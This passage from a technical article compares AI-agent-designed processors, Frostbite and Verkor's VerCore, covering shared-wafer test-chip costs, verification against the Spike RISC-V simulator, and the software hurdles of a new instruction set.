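A test chip can cost far less if it shares a wafer with other customers' designs. A full set of 7-nanometre masks costs on the order of $10 million and can print about 800 square millimetres at once. A test chip of 4 square millimetres, enough for a 0.792-square-millimetre quad and its supporting circuits, would take up 0.5% of that area, so its share of the mask cost would be about $50,000. Wafers, packaging and the organiser's fee would cost extra. Shared runs follow a fixed schedule, offer fewer manufacturing options and produce few chips, but a handful is enough to measure performance per watt.

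### Verkor's processor

No factory can make VerCore, the earlier AI-made core from the startup Verkor, as it stands, because Krishna and colleagues used ASAP7, the academic 7-nanometre kit, for its layout. Verkor's agent, Design Conductor, produced the layout in 12 hours from a 219-word list of requirements. The layout reached 1.48 GHz against a target of 1.6 GHz.

VerCore's 1.48 GHz is also weak evidence about Frostbite's 500 MHz. VerCore starts one instruction per cycle and occupies about 0.0028 square millimetres without its caches, so nearly 300 such cores would fit in the area of a quad. A small core without large memories is much easier to run at a high clock speed.

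According to TechSpot, Verkor had tested the core only in simulation and planned to show an FPGA version at a design conference. Tom's Hardware also reported plans to release the RTL and build scripts (*AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec*).

| | Frostbite | Redwood | VerCore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | General-purpose CPU | AI accelerator | General-purpose CPU core |
| Most advanced result | 7-nanometre layout at 500 MHz | Language models running on an FPGA at 250 MHz | Layout at 1.48 GHz with an academic kit |
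| FPGA version | Planned | Working | Planned when announced |
| Manufactured chip reported | No | No | No |
| Instruction set | New | Not a general-purpose CPU | Existing (RISC-V) |

Using RISC-V gave Verkor's agent an independent way to find mistakes. Spike, an established RISC-V simulator, computes what each instruction should do, and the agent compared VerCore's results with Spike's step by step. In one test, Spike wrote a value to register 2 while VerCore wrote a different value to register 5. The agent traced the fault to a jump. VerCore had already fetched the instruction after the jump and executed it instead of discarding it.

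No established simulator exists for Frostbite's new instruction set. The company can check a program's final answer by running the same Vine program on an ordinary computer, but it can check each instruction only against its own model. If the model and the RTL implement an instruction incorrectly in the same way, their results will match and the check will miss the error. Running many outside programs on an FPGA would help expose such errors.

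Building a CPU for a familiar instruction set can be weaker evidence of design skill. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), Verkor's follow-up paper, notes the objection that the language models may have seen open RISC-V cores during training, which would have made designing one easier. For the new paper, the agent built an accelerator for compressing the working memory of language models in about 80 hours. Frostbite's agents had even less to copy because they also had to devise the instruction set.

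### Existing programs

A compiled program consists of numbers that encode instructions for one processor family, so x86 and Arm programs do not run on Frostbite. Existing RISC-V compilers can produce programs for VerCore, so Verkor could test it with CoreMark, a standard C benchmark, without rewriting the benchmark in a new language.

Recompiling is harder for Frostbite because many C programs share memory between parts of the code, which interaction nets do not allow. A compiler could treat all memory as a single value and pass it from step to step, but the steps would then have to run in order, losing most of the parallelism. To keep the parallelism, a compiler would have to prove which parts of memory are independent, or a programmer would have to rewrite the code in Vine.

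Emulation avoids rewriting programs, but it uses extra energy to imitate each instruction. If it increased Frostbite's energy use tenfold, the average 4.59-fold lead would become a 2.2-fold disadvantage. Apple's Rosetta 2 translates x86 programs for Arm processors with a much smaller loss, partly because both processor families use registers and shared memory in similar ways.

An operating system would let Frostbite manage several programs, storage and network connections by itself, but existing applications would still need a compiler or an emulator to run on it. Until suitable software exists, Frostbite could work beside a conventional CPU, as graphics chips do, and run only the programs written for it. If those programs account for half of a device's processor energy and their energy savings match the benchmark average, total processor energy would fall by 39%, not counting the energy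 needed to move data between the two processors.
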